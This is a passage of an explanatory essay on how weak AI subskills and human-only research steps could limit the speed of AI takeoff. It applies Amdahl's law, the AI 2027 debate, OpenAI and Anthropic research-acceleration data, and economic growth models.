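Daily use reveals things that tests can't, because it includes rare events and later consequences. Human drivers have a crash with serious injuries about once every five million miles on the kinds of routes Waymo drives, so no practical road test could measure that risk. Automated tests also couldn't have predicted which merged code changes would need fixing months later. But adoption depends on much more than ability, so slow adoption doesn't imply that a subskill is missing.

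Mollick's essay gives an example of a limit outside the AI. If AI found ten times as many promising drugs, trials would still have to recruit patients and wait for results, and regulators would still have to review the applications. A driverless taxi company similarly needs permission to operate, someone to accept liability for crashes, and enough passengers to pay for cars with expensive sensors. Any of these could hold back a car that already drives better than people. If the rules changed, rides could increase suddenly, and the increase would look like a breakthrough in AI.

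The opposite mistake is also possible, because a service can expand quickly on easy roads while a weakness such as driving on ice remains. The available data may also make the technology as a whole look better than it is, because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies don't. The IIHS therefore could not calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox.

Pull request acceptance rates are also an imperfect measure of AI ability. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research finding that many pull requests were rejected because a reviewer abandoned them or someone else had submitted the same change. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on a manual reading of 717 agent-written pull requests, concluded that acceptance rates reflect both the agent's ability and each project's way of working. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure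 as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that projects accepted openly AI-written changes less often than human-written ones for nearly every type of change, but found no such gap when the programmer hadn't disclosed the AI's role. Reviewers may be stricter with work they know an AI did, or programmers may supervise the AI more closely when they submit its work as their own.

Random assignment should remove such distortions, and METR used it to measure how AI affects the speed of experienced programmers. Models from early 2025 slowed them down. Newer models seem to speed them up, but METR (2026) now considers its method unreliable because some programmers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the trial. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the trial measured.

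## AI research and economic growth with some steps left to humans

Faster programming matters for takeoff mainly because programming is part of AI research, so AI that speeds it up helps build its own successor. But AI researchers also decide what to investigate, design experiments, wait for results and judge what they mean, and people still do much of this work. Similarly, AI may take over most tasks in the economy long before it takes over all of them. The steps left to people could limit the speed of both AI research and economic growth.

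### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If AI makes 90% of the work instant and leaves the rest unchanged, a ten-hour job still takes one hour, so the job gets at most 10 times faster. In general, doing a share s of the work k times faster makes the whole job 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k) times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
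|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Improving AI at the steps it already does has diminishing returns, while extending it to more steps raises the limit on how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose AI already does 90% of a job 100 times faster. Extending that share to 99% at the same speed makes the whole job five times faster, whereas making the original 90% instant makes it only 9% faster.

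The law assumes that the amount of work in each step stays the same. That assumption often fails in research, because someone who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them.

### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Byrnes used for comparison, depends on very large speed-ups in AI research. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a LessWrong critique, lists its median estimates for three stages. The years of human work in the table assume no help from AI and no growth in computing power.

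| Stage | Years of human work | Speed-up from AI at the start | Years at that speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 times | 0.7 |
| From there to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 times | 0.8 |
| From there to superintelligence in every field | 95 | 250 times | 0.4 |

More than a century of work therefore takes less than two years, and the speed-up reaches 2,000-fold by the end. If a tenth of the work stayed at human speed, the speed-up could never exceed tenfold, and the three stages would take about 12 years.

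The critic thought that some work would stay at human speed. For a speed-up of 2,000, at most 0.05% of the original work could do so, or about an hour of a person's working year. But building a model includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. The critic's example divides AI research into 200 activities that each take at least 0.1% of the effort. If AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and no help with the last 10, at least 1% of the work stays at human speed, so progress can be at most 100 times faster.

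*AI 2027* had already answered a simpler version of this objection. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up at all, Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up everything else to a factor of two. But an AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the rate of progress. This is offsetting, in which a strong subskill reduces the work that falls to a weak one. The critic agreed that this could happen but doubted it would work for every bottleneck, and expected AI to become good at carrying out experiments well before it became good at choosing them.

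Ryan Greenblatt, who also debated Byrnes, changed the critic's mind by replying that the scenario's milestones refer to "the capability of the weakest bottlenecking capability". A superhuman AI researcher in this sense can do everything the best human researcher does, but faster and more cheaply, so by definition it is not useless at any activity. One commenter calculated that, in the example of 200 activities, if the AI is only as good as people at the last 10 but runs 30 times as fast, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000.

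The critic answered that speed doesn't make up for poor quality, since even many fast AIs might be worth little if they choose bad experiments. That is true, but such AIs would not have reached the milestone. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, and considered raising the estimates of how long the milestones would take to reach. The weak subskill still matters, but it now delays the start of the fast period instead of slowing progress during it.

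How long that delay lasts depends on how unevenly AI's research skills improve. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's forecasters, expects those skills to stay at fairly similar levels. Computers can check a short program easily, but the intermediate steps of a months-long programming project are about as hard to check as other vague work. An AI that mastered such projects would therefore probably have mastered much else. Lifland also thinks research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, carries over between fields. The critic still doubted this and named progress on messy tasks as the main open question.

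Computing power is a separate limit that even a perfect AI researcher would face. One commenter guessed that the best employees of an AI company get ten times as much out of the same computing power as the median employee. If so, an AI that surpassed the best employees by twice the gap between them and the median would get a hundred times as much out of it as the best employees do. This is a bold extrapolation, because nobody knows whether experiments can be improved that far.

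### Uneven success inside OpenAI

Data from AI companies can show whether their research still has weak links. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how well its coding agents do the tasks its researchers give them. The agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Across tasks that would take a person two to four hours, unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and across tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

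Improving the weaker skill could save more time than perfecting the stronger one. In a simple example, a team spends half its time on each of the two kinds of work, a success takes no human time, and a failure takes as much human time as doing the task by hand. The agents would make this team 2.1 times as fast. A perfect success rate on monitoring would raise that to 2.7, but a 79% success rate on serving code would raise it to 4.8.

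OpenAI cautions that researchers choose which tasks to delegate and may have changed their choices. If agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, their overall success rate is 35% when researchers delegate equal numbers of each, and 50% when four-fifths of the tasks are easy. The rate can therefore rise without any gain in ability. It can also fail to rise when ability improves, if researchers delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents. Delegated tasks are only part of the job, so the figures don't measure the share of research that AI can do.

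In September, OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided when to scale up a system. More than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law implies.

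AI has already removed some bottlenecks. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers who needed help with failed experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at fixing broken experiments, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Automating this step freed specialists to put more effort into other steps in the research.

Academic scientists use AI even more unevenly. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages, and scientists asked for a clarification, check or revision after about a third of their requests. Usage patterns show where scientists find AI useful or convenient, which may differ from where it is most capable.

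### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Success rates on single tasks don't show how much research as a whole has sped up. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

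The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

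METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled in speed, it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Amdahl's law gives the same speed-up when 40% of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before. In a survey about a hypothetical trade, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep coding agents. That trade would break even if the agents let each remaining person do about 1.7 times as much. Both figures are rough, and the second is only an opinion, but they are far below the speed-ups of 25 times and more in *AI 2027*.

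A small experiment found faster gains on one narrow task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This task has a clear measure of success that a computer can report within minutes.

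Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence from Anthropic also concerns tasks with clear answers. A weak subskill such as judgement might therefore hold back real research more than these figures suggest. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that no weak subskill has stopped progress so far, but it isn't evidence that none will matter once AI does more of the work.

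### Two limits on automated research

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates how far AI could speed up research while people still do part of it. In the model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The model holds the number of researchers and the amount of computing power fixed, so any acceleration has to come from better software.

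If people alone would produce research at a rate L, and AI can do a share α of the tasks, total research can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table gives this limit as a multiple of what people would produce alone.

| Share of tasks left to people | Elasticity 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 370 |
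| 1% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

The column for an elasticity of zero follows Amdahl's law. Research then needs every task in fixed proportions, and people who no longer do the automated 90% can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. With a higher elasticity, extra output from the automated tasks also partly makes up for the limited output of the tasks left to humans. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from another model of AI automation, and reports that similar models use 0.5 to 0.67.

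The second limit is the supply of AI labour. Total research can't exceed what people and AI would produce together if both could do every task. If a company's computers can run enough AI to match the labour of its human staff, research can at most double, even if AI can do 99% of the tasks. Greater capability spreads the same computing power over more tasks, so only greater efficiency adds to the number of automated researchers.

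Tadepalli asks when these two quantities could sustain an intelligence explosion, which here means AI progress that keeps accelerating without more computing power or people. Ideas get harder to find, so each improvement in AI takes more research than the last. Progress therefore accelerates only if efficiency and the limit set by the tasks left to people both more than double whenever total research effort to date doubles. If either falls short, it eventually slows the whole process, however fast the other grows. The weakest-link rule therefore applies to these two quantities, though it doesn't apply strictly to the tasks.

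In recent data, a doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the threshold of 2. The limit set by human tasks is much less of a problem, because the same doubling cuts the share of tasks left to people by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the limit 11-fold.

These estimates are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect scattered and noisy evidence. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the draws. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 2% for the elasticity.

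The elasticity matters little in this model because the tasks left to people disappear fast. Even at an elasticity of zero, the central estimates would meet the second condition, with each doubling of research effort giving 1.35 doublings of the limit instead of 3.45. At that elasticity, the condition would fail if long tasks made up much more of research than Tadepalli assumes. At the pessimistic end of that range, each doubling of effort gives only about 0.54 doublings of the limit.

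The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that makes the work left to people disappear quickly. Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Under this assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. But METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 showed that AI's failures depend on more than task length, and METR's horizons come mostly from software. If AI remains unable to do some kind of task, such as deciding what to research, however short the task is, the share left to people will stop shrinking.

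Suppose the share of steps left to humans stops falling at 5%. Research could then be at most 20 times as fast as with people alone if the elasticity of substitution is zero, and about 2,200 times as fast if it is 0.61. Either limit would rule out an endless explosion but still allow a great deal of progress. In the model, the elasticity hardly affects whether an explosion starts, but it would greatly affect where the explosion stops.

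The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If AI becomes better than the best people at choosing what to research, the model counts this only as greater efficiency at that task. It therefore can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which plays a large part in *AI 2027*.

### Growth in the whole economy

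Jones and Tonetti apply the weak-link idea to the economy, with an elasticity well below one. In their model, firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it as cheaply as people, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, as machines keep getting better at the task while people hardly do. On individual tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's.

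With an elasticity below one, this gain fades. As machines produce more of what they are good at, each further unit adds less, and the tasks still done by people hold back total output. Growth then falls towards the slow rate at which people improve, unless machines take over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automating new tasks has mattered by imagining that American businesses had automated no new ones after 1950. Machines would have improved just as fast, but 87% of the growth up to 2023 in total factor productivity, the part of output that more capital and labour can't explain, would not have happened. The estimate depends on which tasks machines took over and when. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research for this information, and they call the measurement "heroic".

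Their forecasts add a feedback loop in which automation speeds up the search for new ideas, which in turn speed up automation. They run two versions of the model.

| Version | What AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| History of US private business | Continues past automation | Growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| History of the computer industry | Makes the whole economy behave like computing | Growth explodes around 2060 |

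In the second version, income becomes infinite in a finite time, so the model has left out whatever would eventually limit growth. Both versions have weak links, and growth accelerates for decades in both. One projects forward the history of business in general, and the other that of the computer industry, which automated its tasks much faster. Whether growth explodes depends on whether the last tasks are automated, and the speed of automation determines when that happens.

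Critics of the paper doubt both its weak links and its pace. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that new ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim them at the bottlenecks. The model also treats machines and people as alternatives for each task. If AI instead helps people do the bottleneck tasks, productivity in those tasks rises faster even before anyone automates them. Finally, the model leaves out digital workers, AI systems that do a person's job and whose numbers grow with investment. With enough of them, labour would no longer be scarce.

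On the pace, the same essay objects that the model relies on more than 40 years of data, in which the last three to five years carry little weight. It also objects that the model merges AI research with all other research, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. The essay admits that proposing such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them, and it offers no growth forecast of its own.

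Under Tadepalli's model, a critic who expects fast growth gains much more by arguing that automation will speed up than by arguing about the elasticity. With a fixed workforce and abundant machines, the limit on output grows at the rate at which human tasks disappear, divided by 1 − σ, where σ is the elasticity. If 2% of the remaining human tasks disappear each year, output can grow by about 2.9% a year at an elasticity of 0.3, and by 4% at 0.5. If 20% disappear each year, it can grow by almost 30% even at 0.3. Once no human tasks remain, the elasticity no longer prevents explosive growth.

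Recent evidence on AI is a good reason to expect desk work to be automated faster than in the first version of the forecast, which extrapolates from a period when machines could rarely write, program or reason about an unfamiliar problem. The evidence is a weaker guide to nursing, building or repair, where a machine also needs a capable body. The economy includes both kinds of work, but AI research needs little physical work, so research could accelerate long before total output does.

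### Date and speed

Whether a weak subskill delays takeoff or slows it depends partly on when takeoff is considered to start. If it starts at human level, and human level means matching people at every step of research, as in *AI 2027*, the weakest subskill determines the starting date by definition. Progress after that should be fast, because AI will already be far better than experts at the other subskills. If human level means that AI contributes as much to research as people do, takeoff starts earlier, and the weak subskill slows its first part.

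The century of work in *AI 2027* can illustrate the size of both effects. Suppose AI can do 90% of the work instantly, while the other 10% stays at human speed until developers automate it, which raises the overall speed-up to 250x.

| When developers automate the last tenth | Progress made by then | Time to finish all 117 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| At once | None | 0.5 years |
| After 3 years | 30 years of work | 3.3 years |
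| After 6 years | 60 years of work | 6.2 years |
| Never | – | 11.7 years |

Each year of delay in repairing the weak link postpones the end by almost a year, and the speed after the repair is the same in every case. Even without a repair, more than a century of progress takes less than twelve years, so having to rely on people for the weak link would slow takeoff but not prevent it.

A weak link in AI research therefore determines how fast progress is while the weak link lasts and when a faster period can begin. It has much less effect on the speed of that later period, which depends on computing power, how efficiently AI uses it, and how long experiments take. The current roughly twofold speed-up is consistent with an early stage in which people still do much of the work, though it could also come from AI helping modestly with every step.

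The faster period can begin gradually. If the share of research left to people halves every year, from 50% to 25% and then 12.5%, Amdahl's limit on the overall speedup doubles every year, from 2 to 4 and then 8. In this case, there is no jump when AI passes the experts on any one step. A sudden jump would require AI to take over a long-standing human step all at once, with enough computing power available for research to speed up. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. If it becomes the main limit before AI takes over the last human task, automating that task will barely change the pace of research.
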